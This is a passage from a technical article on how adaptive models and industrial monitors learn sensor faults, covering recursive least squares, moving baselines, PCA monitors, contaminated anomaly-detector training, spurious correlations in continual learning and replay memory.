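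Goel and colleagues prove that, with noise-free data from a linear system, the RLS prediction error goes to zero whether or not the input satisfies this condition, but without it the parameter estimates may not converge to the true values. In one of their examples, the two inputs are always equal and the true parameters are 0.4 and 1.4. RLS can learn only the sum of the parameters, so estimates that start at zero both approach 0.9. A small prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a learner has the right parameters.

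Forgetting makes a long period without variation more dangerous. RLS stores a matrix P, called the covariance matrix, which sets how strongly the next reading can change the parameters. It updates the inverse of P at each step:

P⁻¹ ← λP⁻¹ + φφᵀ

While the sensor is stuck at 1, each reading adds information about w + c but none about w − c. The forgetting factor keeps discounting the earlier information about w − c, so the corresponding part of P grows by a factor of 1/λ per sample. With λ = 0.99, it is 2.7 times its original size after 100 samples and about 23,000 times after 1,000. *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation* (2025) calls this wind-up and notes that it makes the estimates much less robust to noise.

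The first readings after the repair then have a very large effect on the parameters. Suppose RLS trained on readings with mean 0 and variance 1 before the sensor stuck at 1 for 1,000 samples. Those samples tightly constrain its prediction for a reading of 1 to about 6. If the first good reading is 3, with a target of 6, RLS fits both points with a flat line, w ≈ 0 and c ≈ 6. An error of 1 in that target would shift the slope by 0.5, compared with about 0.03 in normal operation. If the first good reading were 1.1, close to the stuck value, the same error would shift the slope by more than 5.

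Goel and colleagues prevent this growth in P by forgetting only in directions where new readings contain information. In their examples P stays bounded, but the parameters still settle on wrong values, because no forgetting rule can recover information missing from the readings. Plain gradient learning has no P, but in an adaptive controller, feedback through the sensors can make the parameters themselves grow.

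### When one sensor's fault changes another's weight

When a model has several inputs, a fault in one sensor can change how the model uses the others. Suppose a model predicts y = 2x by adding the readings of two sensors that both measure x, each with a weight of 1. The second sensor fails and reads 0. Its weight stays at 1, because each update is proportional to the reading, while the weight of the working sensor rises to 2. After the repair, the model predicts 2x + x = 3x.

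Further training brings the prediction back to 2x. But because the two readings are again identical, both weights fall by the same amount, to 1.5 and 0.5. From then on, the predictions look perfect, but the weights stay unequal. The model now depends more on the first sensor than it did before the fault. If that sensor fails next and reads 0, the prediction falls to 0.5x, whereas with equal weights it would have fallen only to x.

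Žliobaitė and Hollmén analysed this sensitivity for frozen linear models whose failed sensors show a constant value. In one of their examples, four inputs all equal the target. Weights of ¼ each predict perfectly, and so do weights of 2, −1½, 1 and −½. With equal weights, losing one sensor causes a mean squared error of about 0.06 on data with a variance of 1. With the uneven weights, the expected error after one failure is higher than if the model always predicted the average.

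They recommend first combining correlated inputs into a few independent components, then training with a penalty on large weights. For the two-sensor learner, a small penalty on the squared weights would slowly pull the weights from 1.5 and 0.5 back towards 1 and 1, because 1² + 1² is less than 1.5² + 0.5².

### What carries over to neural networks

In the straight-line model, an update on a reading z also changes the prediction at every other input. At an input x′, the change is

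α·e·(1 + z·x′)

For the sensor stuck at 1, the bracket is 2 at x′ = 1, 4 at x′ = 3 and 0 at x′ = −1. The fault therefore raised the prediction by 4 at x′ = 1 and by 8 at x′ = 3, and did not change it at x′ = −1.

The equivalent of that bracket in a neural network is the neural tangent kernel, which *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) derives. For two inputs, the kernel multiplies the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to each shared parameter and adds up the products. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, interprets it as the network's measure of similarity. The larger the kernel between two inputs, the more an update on one is likely to change the prediction for the other. A fault can therefore alter predictions for inputs that never occurred during it. In the linear model, the formula gives the affected inputs in advance, but a network's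 kernel generally changes during training, so a calculation made before the fault may no longer apply after it.

Attenuation also occurs in neural networks. Ting trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 examples of y = 2x with noise in x. When the noise had the same spread as the inputs, the predictions covered only about half the true range, as the linear formula implies. Penalising large weights made no difference. The true relationship was a straight line, so the test doesn't show that the formula holds for curved ones. Ting notes that no simple formula exists for those.

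*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested deep networks that use an extra variable to correct for a distorting influence on images. The researchers varied that variable from noise-free to pure noise. The bias shrank as the training set grew when the variable was noise-free, but levelled off above zero when it was noisy.

After a sensor is repaired, a linear model returns to the right parameters if it forgets old data and receives enough clean, varied readings, but a deep network may not. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) trained image classifiers on blurred pictures for a time and then on sharp ones. Early blur reduced the final accuracy, while blur introduced later in training had little or no effect.

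*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) examined what happens when only one of several sources fails during training. In a single-layer linear model with uncorrelated inputs, disabling one sensor did not affect the other weights. With a second linear layer, the sensors shared parameters, so disabling one stopped the network from learning to use the other, although the network eventually recovered. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found that such effects grow with depth.

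In nonlinear networks, the damage could last. Kleinman and colleagues gave each half of an image to a separate pathway and blurred one half at the start of training. Accuracy remained lower even after 180 more epochs (passes through the training data) with normal images. If the blur lasted long enough, the units in the final layer responded only to the pathway that had always received sharp input. The two-sensor line ended up with a similar imbalance, but its predictions recovered fully.

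More recent work suggests the loss is less permanent. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the 2017 result and then reset the learning rate, the network's step size, to its initial value when the clean images began. This almost closed the gap. Much of the damage may have lasted because the training schedule had already reduced the learning rate before the clean images arrived.

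The loss of accuracy also depended on the type of corruption. At moderate severity, brightness changes, which resemble an offset or gain error, caused no measurable loss, while pixelation lowered accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. When Pawlak corrupted only some classes of image, the damage was harder to notice in the overall accuracy, and resetting the learning rate helped less. A sensor that fails only in frost could cause a similarly local error.

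These experiments apply most directly to a device that starts learning at installation, because a model already trained on good data has passed its most sensitive period. The networks also had 160 or more epochs of clean data in which to recover, probably far more than a deployed learner would get.

Choosing a step size involves the same dilemma for networks as for the intercept. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) continued to train language models on low-quality social media posts. A learning rate of 0.0001 made the models deteriorate faster, while 0.000001 largely prevented the decline. But the models also learned less from the new text at the smaller rate, with training loss falling from 4.57 to only 3.03, compared with 2.20 at the larger rate. Although the experiment used posts rather than sensor readings, together with Pawlak's result it suggests using a low learning rate during a fault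 and a high one after the repair. This would require knowing when the fault began and ended.

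## When a model learns a fault as normal operation

Factories and power plants use monitors to detect when a fault begins. A monitor is a model of normal operation that raises an alarm when sensor readings differ too much from its predictions. Many monitors keep learning while the plant runs, so a slow sensor fault can gradually change the model that should detect it. In this process, called absorption, the model learns to predict the faulty readings, so they no longer look abnormal. The operators then get no alarm and have no reason to inspect the sensor.

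### Why monitors keep learning

A monitor with fixed parameters compares today's plant with the plant when engineers collected the training data. Pumps wear and catalysts lose activity, so even a healthy plant slowly drifts away from that data. Li, Yue and colleagues (2000), in *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring*, identified these slow, normal changes as a cause of false alarms and proposed two ways to update the monitor as new readings arrive. Portnoy, Melendez and colleagues (2016), in *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection*, were still working on the rise in false alarms as a plant ages.

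A simulation by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *An adaptive DISSIM algorithm for statistical process monitoring*, shows both the benefit and the difficulty of updating a monitor. They raised the mean of one signal driving a small process from 0 to 0.5 over 500 time steps and defined this change as normal. A fixed monitor began to raise false alarms after about 200 steps. The alarms stopped once they updated it with recent data. They then made a shift of the same size in a single step and defined that as a fault, which the updated monitor soon detected.

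A shift of 0.5 therefore counted as normal or faulty depending on how fast it happened. This works if real faults are always abrupt, but sensor drift is gradual. Zhao and colleagues list sensor drift, along with ageing equipment, among the normal slow changes that a monitor should follow. They warn that an updated model may adapt to a small, slow fault, and that telling such a fault from normal change may take knowledge of the process, but they tested only abrupt faults.

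### A baseline that follows the sensor

The simplest monitor stores one number, a baseline m, and compares each reading z with it. It raises an alarm if the residual r = z − m is above 3 or below −3. To keep up with ageing, it then moves the baseline by 5% of the residual:

m ← m + 0.05·r

This is the rule by which the straight-line model learned its intercept, with a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.01.

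Suppose the true quantity stays at 0, the random noise is negligible, and the sensor starts to drift upwards by 0.1 per step. At each step, the reading rises by 0.1 and the baseline rises by 0.05 times the residual, r. The residual grows as long as the reading rises faster than the baseline, and levels off at r = 2, where 0.05·r = 0.1. At step n, the residual is 2(1 − 0.95ⁿ).

| Step | Residual from a baseline frozen at 0 | Moving baseline | Residual from the moving baseline |
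|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| 31 | 3.1 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.15 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 8.01 | 1.99 |

The frozen baseline raises an alarm at step 31, but the moving baseline never does, because its residual stays below 3 however large the sensor's error becomes.

Suppose a technician replaces the sensor after step 100 during routine maintenance. The new sensor correctly reads 0, but the baseline has reached 8.1, so the residual is −8.1 and the alarm finally sounds. It keeps sounding for 20 readings, until the baseline has fallen far enough. The technician could easily conclude that the new sensor is defective.

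If a reading drifts by d per step and the baseline moves by a fraction α of each residual, the residual settles at d/α. With α = 0.05 and an alarm at 3, any drift of up to 0.15 per step goes undetected. The formula is the same whether the sensor or the machine is changing, so if engineers choose α so that wear that shifts the reading by 0.1 per step causes no false alarms, a sensor drift of 0.1 per step will also go undetected.

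A slower baseline helps detect the drift but brings back the false alarms. With α = 0.01, the residual rises towards 10 and passes 3 at step 36, only five steps later than with the frozen baseline. But real wear faster than 0.03 per step would now set off the alarm too. The textbook *Statistical Monitoring of Complex Multivariate Processes* gives particular attention to the speed of adaptation and requires that an adapted monitor still be able to detect abnormal behaviour.

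Even a sudden fault can stop triggering the alarm. If the sensor jumps to 5 and stays there, the alarm sounds at once, but the baseline keeps moving toward the faulty reading. After 10 readings the residual falls below 3 and the alarm stops, even though the sensor still reads 5 too high. An operator who returned from a break after that would see nothing wrong on the screen.

### Training only on data that raised no alarm

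An obvious remedy is to update the baseline only with readings that raised no alarm. This simple form of gating works for the sudden fault. The first residual is 5, which raises an alarm, so the baseline stays at 0 and the alarm continues until somebody responds.

The check doesn't catch the drift. The residual never exceeds 2, so every drifting reading passes and the numbers in the table don't change. Because the check and the alarm use the same comparison, any fault too slow to trigger the alarm also enters the training data.

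Random noise makes the remedy work somewhat better than this. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the alarm limit of 3 is the usual three standard deviations. When the average residual nears 2, about one reading in six exceeds 3. The check discards these readings, which would have moved the baseline most. The baseline then rises by less than 0.1 per step and falls further behind the sensor, until the alarm is almost constant.

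At half that drift, 0.05 per step, the check fails again. The average residual settles at about 1.1, and about 3% of readings set off the alarm, compared with 0.3% when the sensor works. An operator who counted alarms might notice the increase, but the baseline would still follow the sensor. With this much noise, the check stops the baseline from absorbing drift only if the drift is faster than about 0.07 per step.

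Zhao and colleagues use a more elaborate rule. When their alarm sounds, the software updates the model with the readings archived as normal since the last update, then scores the current readings again. If the alarm disappears, the software attributes it to an outdated model and keeps the updated one. This can fail on slow drift, because the archive may already contain the early drifting readings, which raised no alarm when they arrived.

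The remedy also has a drawback when the sensor is right. If the plant itself shifts by 5, perhaps because operators changed its settings, the gated baseline never learns the new level and the alarm continues until someone resets it. Distinguishing a sensor fault from a real change in the plant takes evidence from outside that sensor. Someone who deliberately falsifies readings can exploit the same weakness by changing them gradually enough.

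### Monitoring many sensors with principal component analysis

Industrial plants have dozens of sensors whose readings tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes these shared movements with a few directions called principal components. A PCA monitor can therefore raise an alarm when each reading is plausible by itself but the combination is unusual.

Take two thermometers in the same water pipe, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They normally agree, so the first component is the line on which both readings are equal. If both read 2, the point lies on the line and the water is simply warm. If the first reads 2 and the second reads 0, the nearest point on the line is (1, 1). The difference is (1, −1), and its squared length is 2. Engineers call this squared length the squared prediction error:

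SPE = ‖x − PPᵀx‖²

Here x is the vector of rescaled readings and the columns of P are the components the monitor keeps. A second statistic, T², measures how far the readings have moved along those components compared with their usual spread. It would rise if both thermometers read 6.

A PCA monitor with fixed parameters can still be slow to detect drift. Liu and Liu (2019), in *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC*, added a simulated drift of 2.5 °C to one water-temperature sensor's readings in data from a building's air-conditioning plant in Singapore. Ordinary PCA flagged only 111 of the 1,032 drifting samples and did not detect the drift steadily until around the 900th. If the drift grew evenly, the sensor was more than 2 °C off by then.

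Much of the delay came from using one model for several operating conditions. When Liu and Liu built separate models according to which chillers and pumps were running and whether people were at work, they flagged 715 samples. None of these models updated during the test, so the result shows late detection rather than a model learning the fault. But ordinary PCA left 921 drifting samples unflagged, which suggests how much faulty data a monitor could learn from if it trained on everything it didn't flag.

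### Recursive and moving-window updates

Recursive PCA updates the monitor after every reading without storing the old data. Wang, Krüger and Irwin (2005), in *Process Fault Diagnosis Using Recursive Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, describe the procedure. When a reading arrives, the software does the following:

1. It updates the mean and standard deviation of each sensor.
2. It updates the correlation matrix, which records how strongly each pair of sensors varies together.
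3. It recalculates the principal components from that matrix.
4. It recalculates the alarm limits.
5. It updates the monitoring statistics.

Wang and colleagues insist on scoring each new reading with the model from the previous step. If the model were updated first, it would already have shifted towards the reading, making the monitor less sensitive. This precaution can't undo the effect of earlier drifting readings on the model.

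Drift can enter through the first four steps. The updated mean behaves like the moving baseline, and the updated standard deviation then makes the remaining residual look smaller. With noise of standard deviation 1 and a settled residual of 2, the average squared residual is 1 + 4 = 5. If the software uses the square root of this average as its estimate of the standard deviation, the estimate rises from 1 to about 2.2, and the settled residual falls from 2 standard deviations to about 0.9.

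The same calculation works for any steady drift. Dividing a settled residual r by the new standard deviation gives r/√(1 + r²), which is always below 1. A limit of three standard deviations can therefore detect a steady drift only before the scale has adapted.

Drift also makes the two thermometers disagree more often, so the correlation between them falls. This increases the usual SPE, and the software raises the alarm limit to match. A later fault of a different kind, such as a spike in the second thermometer's readings, would then also be harder to detect.

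Moving-window PCA keeps a fixed number of recent readings instead. At each step, it adds the newest reading, drops the oldest, and recalculates the means, standard deviations, correlations, components and limits. *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA* (2005), by the same three researchers, speeds this up by adapting the existing statistics.

The window absorbs drift much as the recursive update does. If the baseline is the average of the last 39 readings, it lags 20 steps behind the next one. At a drift of 0.1 per step, the residual settles at 2, as it did with the 5% rule. After the repair, the window takes 39 good readings to clear the faulty ones and the average is then correct again, whereas the 5% baseline would still be 1.1 too high.

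An update can provide evidence of a fault. Wang and colleagues plotted how much a single update changed the relations between variables, and tested these charts on a simulated catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. After a sudden 1% loss of catalyst flow, the largest changes involved the catalyst level in a pipe that the fault affected. A drifting sensor would be harder to find this way because it spreads the change over many updates. In the moving-baseline example, no single update moves m by more than 0.1.

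In plants that switch between operating modes, an updating monitor is also prone to catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, add a penalty for moving important parameters away from their old values:

J(θ) = J₂(θ) + (θ − θ₁)ᵀ Ω (θ − θ₁)

J₂ measures the fit to the new mode, θ₁ holds the parameters learned from the old one, and the matrix Ω sets how strongly the penalty protects each of those parameters. If a fault began in the second mode, the penalty would slow the model's learning of it. But if the sensor had been faulty during the first mode, the penalty would make it harder for later good data to correct the wrong values.

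### A neural model that came to predict a faulty sensor

Neural networks can learn a fault as normal operation too. *Staying Alive* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep a network accurate as the equipment it models changes. In the largest test, which also used a simulated catalytic cracker, a network with 9,247 parameters predicted 31 process variables over the next 60 time steps. The researchers trained it on normal operation, then let it update during five one-day simulations, each with a different change in the process.

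The update uses an extended Kalman filter, a method from control engineering that estimates unknown quantities from noisy measurements. Here the unknown quantities are the network's parameters. At each step, the software predicts the new readings and calculates the residual e. It also calculates H, which contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to each parameter. The update is then

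K = PH(HᵀPH + R)⁻¹

parameters ← parameters + K·e

P ← (I − KHᵀ)P + Q

The gain K sets how far the residual moves each parameter. It grows with P, which has the same role as in recursive least squares, and shrinks as the assumed measurement noise R increases. Adding Q keeps P from shrinking to zero, so the network never stops learning.

For a single parameter with H = 1, the filter reduces to the moving baseline. The researchers list general settings of 100 for the initial P, 0.1 for Q and 1,000 for R. With these settings, the first update moves the parameter by 9% of the residual, and this share later settles at about 1%. In a network, many parameters can each remove part of the same residual, so the network's predictions can follow the readings much faster.

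Updating all the parameters takes a lot of computation, so Hammond and colleagues also tested updating only those with the largest loss gradients, where a small change would most affect the current error. One version updated only the top 1%. This method suits gradual changes in equipment. But if one faulty sensor caused most of the error, the software would tend to select the parameters that best help the network predict the faulty readings.

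In their discussion, the researchers report that one of the cracker's sensors drifted and the updated network came to predict its faulty readings. They call this potentially pathological and recommend combining updates with fault detection and data validation. They also suggest that the loss gradients might help locate the fault, but leave this to future work.

This observation comes from one plot. The paper didn't vary the size or speed of the drift or compare the network with one trained on correct readings, so it doesn't show how often absorption happens or how fast. Still, the plot is a direct example of a neural network absorbing drift, as the moving baseline does through arithmetic. As with the faulty heat meter, the network would look accurate if it were checked against the recorded readings.

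### Contaminated training data in a water-treatment plant

In a larger experiment, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured how contamination affects different kinds of monitor. They used records of 44 variables from a water-treatment testbed, including periods when the plant was under attack. They trained 11 anomaly detectors on supposedly normal data, then measured how well the detectors found attacks in a clean test set.

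The researchers contaminated the training data in three ways. They added randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal, added the attack records closest to the average normal record, or added noise to some of the normal records. They added or altered a number of records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. The table gives each detector's F1 score after training on clean data and the largest drop in that score across the 12 contaminated conditions.

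| Detector | F1 after clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles between nearby records (ABOD) | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Local density (LOF) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest record (KNN) | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Neural network trained to reconstruct sequences (LSTM-AE) | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Neural network trained to reconstruct single records (AE) | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Clusters (CBLOF) | 0.754 | 0.182 |
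| Robust covariance (MCD) | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| Boundary around normal data (one-class SVM) | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Random trees (isolation forest) | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The five detectors that scored best on clean data had the largest drops in score. Adding 1% random attack records reduced the local-density detector's F1 score from 0.876 to 0.398 and the sequence network's from 0.881 to 0.440. The score of the network for single records declined more gradually, to about 0.57 at 10%.

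Such a small share can matter to the distance-based detector because it scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record, so five similar attack records in the training set are enough to make a sixth look normal. Similarly, if a sensor sticks in an otherwise steady plant, the first few accepted readings could make all the later ones look normal. PCA, by contrast, summarises the whole training set in a few directions, and 1% of the records has little influence on them.

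The stable detectors were less sensitive even when trained on clean data. PCA missed 31% of attack records and the isolation forest missed 42%, compared with 14% for the local-density detector. Choosing a stable detector means accepting more missed attacks in exchange for protection against contamination that may never occur. That may well be reasonable for a monitor that will keep learning from unchecked data for years.

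The researchers' data split probably exaggerated the damage from added records. For ten of the detectors, they split the records at random, so one reading from an attack could enter the training set while the next went into the test set. The detector would then have learned to treat a near-copy of the test reading as normal. But the researchers also made the task easier by resetting the alarm threshold after every contaminated training run, using clean, labelled examples of normal operation and attacks, which a deployed monitor would seldom have.

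Added noise had little effect on any detector, but the test was mild. The noise's standard deviation was only 0.15 times each variable's, so altering 10% of the records increased a variable's overall variance by only about 0.2%. The noise was also independent from one record to the next. Ozbek and colleagues say the result doesn't extend to biased or persistent sensor corruption, which would include most sensor faults that last long enough for a monitor to learn.

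The detectors also trained offline on a fixed set of records, so the experiment leaves out a feedback loop that occurs when a monitor keeps updating. Each faulty reading the monitor learns makes the next one look more normal, so the share of faulty data in its training set can keep growing. Attack records are also a poor substitute for sensor faults, since they may show real changes in the plant. The ranking of detectors is therefore a reason to test the neighbour-based and neural ones carefully before letting them update, but the size of each fall in performance doesn't predict the effect of a drifting sensor.

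## False associations learned from faults, and their storage in replay memory

A monitor that adapts to a fault stops treating it as abnormal. A classifier can also learn to use the fault as evidence. If a camera flickers mostly while bruised apples pass under it, the classifier can learn to treat flicker as a sign of bruising. This is a spurious regularity, a pattern that predicts well in the training stream only because of a fault or coincidence. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the target that the genuine features lack during training, but carries none in use.

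### A bright line across the picture

Suppose a packing station photographs apples, half of them bruised and half sound, and an inspector labels every picture correctly. An intermittent camera fault leaves a bright line across some pictures. It happens to be most active while bruised fruit is passing, so the line appears in 40% of the pictures of bruised apples and 2% of the others. For every 200 apples, the model receives:

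| | Bruised | Sound | Share bruised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| No line | 60 | 98 | 38% |

A model that used only the line would sort 69% of these apples correctly. Once a technician repairs the camera and the line disappears, the model gives every apple a 38% chance of being bruised, although the true rate is 50%, and classifies them all as sound.

A model that also uses the fruit's appearance makes a subtler mistake. If the line is unrelated to an apple's appearance within each class, the line's absence multiplies the odds of bruising by 60/98, or 0.61. When appearance alone suggests a 60% chance of bruising, the model lowers the estimate to 48% and classifies the apple as sound.

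Further learning only partly corrects this. Let s be 1 if the picture has the line and 0 if it doesn't, and let the model calculate the log-odds of bruising as c + ws. During the fault it learns c = −0.49 and w = 3.49. After the repair s is always 0, so c returns to 0 and the predictions become correct. But w stays at 3.49, because each update to it is proportional to s. If another camera later develops the same line, the model will give any apple whose picture has the line a 97% chance of being bruised, even if the new fault affects both classes equally.

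Such a coincidence can easily happen in many data streams, because examples of the same class arrive in runs. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tested a classifier that ignored the images and predicted the most common label among the last few. It scored 50% on one benchmark and 17% on another, where random guessing scored 0.01% and 2%, respectively. If apples arrived in random order, a fault lasting 100 pictures would affect about 50 of each class, but if 200 bruised apples arrived in a row, the same fault could affect only bruised ones.

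Data from the same place, season or operator also arrive in runs. When each site has its own camera, the model can learn to associate a defect in one camera with whatever is common at that site. If a sensor fails in frost, its failure becomes a sign of winter. If one inspector works nights with a faulty lamp, the model can learn that inspector's labelling habits as if they were a property of dimly lit fruit.

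The wind-tunnel gas data described earlier are a real case, since the sensors' drift largely identified the gas. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of cartons contain a watermark. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) describes how networks trained on ImageNet classify other images as cartons when the watermark is added to them. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025) also lists background artefacts in medical images and the signatures of recording devices in audio.

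Most of this research is about predicting classes, but sensor models often predict quantities. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) extends the problem to continuous targets, where a misleading feature can correlate with the target across its whole range. The office sensor that stuck at 25 in February caused a similar problem when the model learned to associate the stuck reading with winter heat use.

In a neural network, a false clue can also weaken what the network learns about the real one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows mathematically, for a small classification problem, that the false clue competes with the real one during training and eventually suppresses it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds this damage throughout the network, with early layers mostly encoding the false clue and late layers mostly losing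 the real one. Resetting a single layer after the fault is repaired is therefore unlikely to remove the association.

### When the false clue changes from task to task

A faulty camera may add a line to its images in spring and a colour cast in autumn. A model trained on both periods might be expected to learn that neither matters. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset called ConCon to test this expectation.

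Each ConCon image shows four computer-generated objects that vary in size, material, shape and colour. The correct answer is "yes" if the image contains both a sphere and a small cube. This rule holds across three successive tasks, but each task also has a confounder, an irrelevant feature that also separates the "yes" images from the "no" images. In the first task, every "yes" image contains a blue object and no "no" image does. The confounder is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third. Each task has 3,000 "yes" and 3,000 "no" training images.

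The dataset comes in two versions. In the strict version, a confounder from one task can appear in either kind of image in the other tasks. In the disjoint version, it appears only in its own task. After training, the researchers tested the networks on images where only the genuine rule determined the answer. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image network. Guessing would give 50%.

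| Training | Strict | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| One after another, with a replay memory of 100 images | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| One after another, keeping all earlier images | 72.6% | 49.9% |
| All three tasks together | 95.7% | 50.0% |

The same network scored 97.0% when it trained on images without confounders, so joint training on the strict version almost eliminated the problem. "Blue means yes" works in the first task but fails in the other two, where blue objects appear in both kinds of image. A rule that fits all three tasks must output "yes" whenever the sphere and small cube are present with at least one confounder. Without that pair, it can output "yes" only if all three confounders are present. Few rules other than the genuine one meet these conditions.

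The disjoint version allows a much easier solution. The rule "blue or metal or large" correctly classifies every training image in all three tasks without using spheres or cubes. With replay, the network still scored at least 99.6% on each of the three confounded tasks after finishing the third, so it had forgotten almost nothing, but the rule it had learned was wrong.

The network that scored 72.6% is the most surprising result in the table, because it ended 23 percentage points below the joint network even though both were training on exactly the same images by the third task. Busch and colleagues argue that a continual learner keeps the information it needed for its earlier decisions, so a network that solved the first task by colour is unlikely to preserve information about cubes. Early blur had a similar effect in the experiments on critical learning periods.

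Learning in sequence doesn't always hurt performance, though. Busch and colleagues also tested a model that first extracts the properties of each object and then reasons about them. On the strict version, it scored 69.9% when it kept all earlier images, nearly the same as the 70.8% it scored with joint training. With a 100-image replay memory, it scored 61.2%.

Sensor faults usually resemble the disjoint version more closely, because a repair removes the fault's mark from later data. In that case, keeping every old example would not be enough by itself. But a real stream normally also contains counterexamples, such as bruised apples photographed by a working camera, whereas no ConCon task contains counterexamples to its own false association.

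*Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) trained networks to separate means of transport, including horses, from other animals, and varied the share of images with a false clue. The clue was a small coloured square that indicated the class, and its colours changed in each of ten tasks. After one task, a network was nearly perfect on images with squares and close to guessing on images without them. When every training image had a square, no method averaged 70% accuracy across the ten tasks, compared with 96.7% for a network trained without squares. When 75% or fewer had one, plain retraining and replay did better than methods designed to ignore changing clues. Starting from a network already trained on trusted images also helped considerably, which supports training a model on checked data before it learns from its own sensors.

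### How one period's fault affects another

Lee and colleagues examined whether a clue learned in one task affects predictions in another. In one dataset, some classes appeared mostly in colour and others mostly in greyscale, at ratios of up to 99 to 1. A camera that lost its colour channels during part of the day could produce similar data. To measure how much a network relied on colour, they changed only the colour of images it had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong.

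A network that learned a skewed task first relied more on colour in a second, balanced task. The effect was stronger with methods that protect old knowledge. When the skewed task came second, it damaged the first task, and methods that adapt freely made this worse. Bias also accumulated over longer sequences. In a set of face photographs, however, plain retraining could remove the earlier bias, so whether bias persists depends on the kind of clue.

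Lesort explains why protecting what a model has learned can be harmful. Methods like the penalty in the multimode process monitor resist changes to the parameters that matter most to the current predictions, so they also preserve any false clue those predictions depend on.

To remedy this, Lee and colleagues stored a memory balanced across classes and groups, such as colour and greyscale, and retrained only the last layer on it after the final task. This reduced the bias in all their tests and lowered accuracy only slightly, if at all. But when Busch and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-18 on strict ConCon, the network scored 49.5%. Balancing also requires knowing which pictures contain the clue, which nobody knows when a fault is undetected.

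Networks don't always learn to rely on a conspicuous artefact. Gu and Shi trained networks on eight groups of classes, then added four more groups and put a magenta square on every image from two of the new ones. DER++, a replay method, classified 60.1% of the marked images correctly with the square visible and 67.6% after the researchers covered it in black. A network trained only on the new classes scored 62.8% with the square and 60.8% without it, so the square helped only a little. Much of this may be because both marked groups had the same square, which could narrow the choice to two groups but couldn't distinguish between them.

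### What happens to a faulty example in replay memory

A replay memory stores past examples so that the learner can train on them again. Many learners fill it by reservoir sampling. Once the memory is full with m examples, the nth example enters with probability m/n and replaces a stored one chosen at random. Every example received so far is then equally likely to be in the memory, so if 5% of them are faulty, about 5% of the stored examples will be too.

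That 5% matters more because of repetition. In *Reliable Replay Through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in 860 updates, with 16 new examples per update and replay batches of 4. If every update includes one replay batch, that makes 3,440 replays, or about 11 for each place in a 300-example memory if they are shared equally. A faulty example stored near the start and never replaced would then enter training about 12 times instead of once. With 3,000 places, the average is only about one replay, so a small memory keeps fewer faulty examples but repeats each one more often.

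Replay also keeps training the model on faulty examples after the repair. If each update uses 16 new examples and 4 old ones, a memory that is 5% faulty still makes 1% of the training data faulty. For the apple model, the stored pictures with lines would keep w high, even if a penalty on large weights would otherwise shrink it. But pictures from before the fault include bruised apples without lines, which help the model learn that an apple can be bruised without a line in the picture. Replay therefore helps most when the memory already holds good data from the same classes.

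Some methods don't choose old examples at random. Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR), from 2019, selects the examples that the next update would damage most. It makes a trial update on the new data and calculates, for each stored example i,

δᵢ = loss after the trial update − loss before it

Stored examples whose loss increases most after a trial update get priority for replay. This makes sense when the stored labels are right, but it can reinforce a wrong one. Suppose a sound apple is stored with the label "bruised", and the model has partly learned the error, giving "bruised" a probability of 0.6. A trial update on good data lowers this to 0.3. With the usual logarithmic loss, the increase is ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. For a correctly labelled bruised apple whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the increase is 0.06. The mislabelled apple's increase is about 12 times as large, so it gets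 priority, and replaying it pushes the model back towards the error that the update would have reduced.

Sun and colleagues give this as a reason not to trust isolated loss increases, but their results show little net harm. They replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels at random in two image datasets and compared uniform replay with a version of MIR that samples in proportion to the loss increase. MIR did better more often than worse, and the two never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points. Perhaps the useful examples MIR selected made up for the mislabeled ones.

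### Methods for purifying the memory

Most methods for removing wrong examples rely on the order in which a network learns them. It usually learns correctly labelled examples first, because they are consistent with one another, and memorises mislabelled ones later, so a small loss early in training suggests a correct label.

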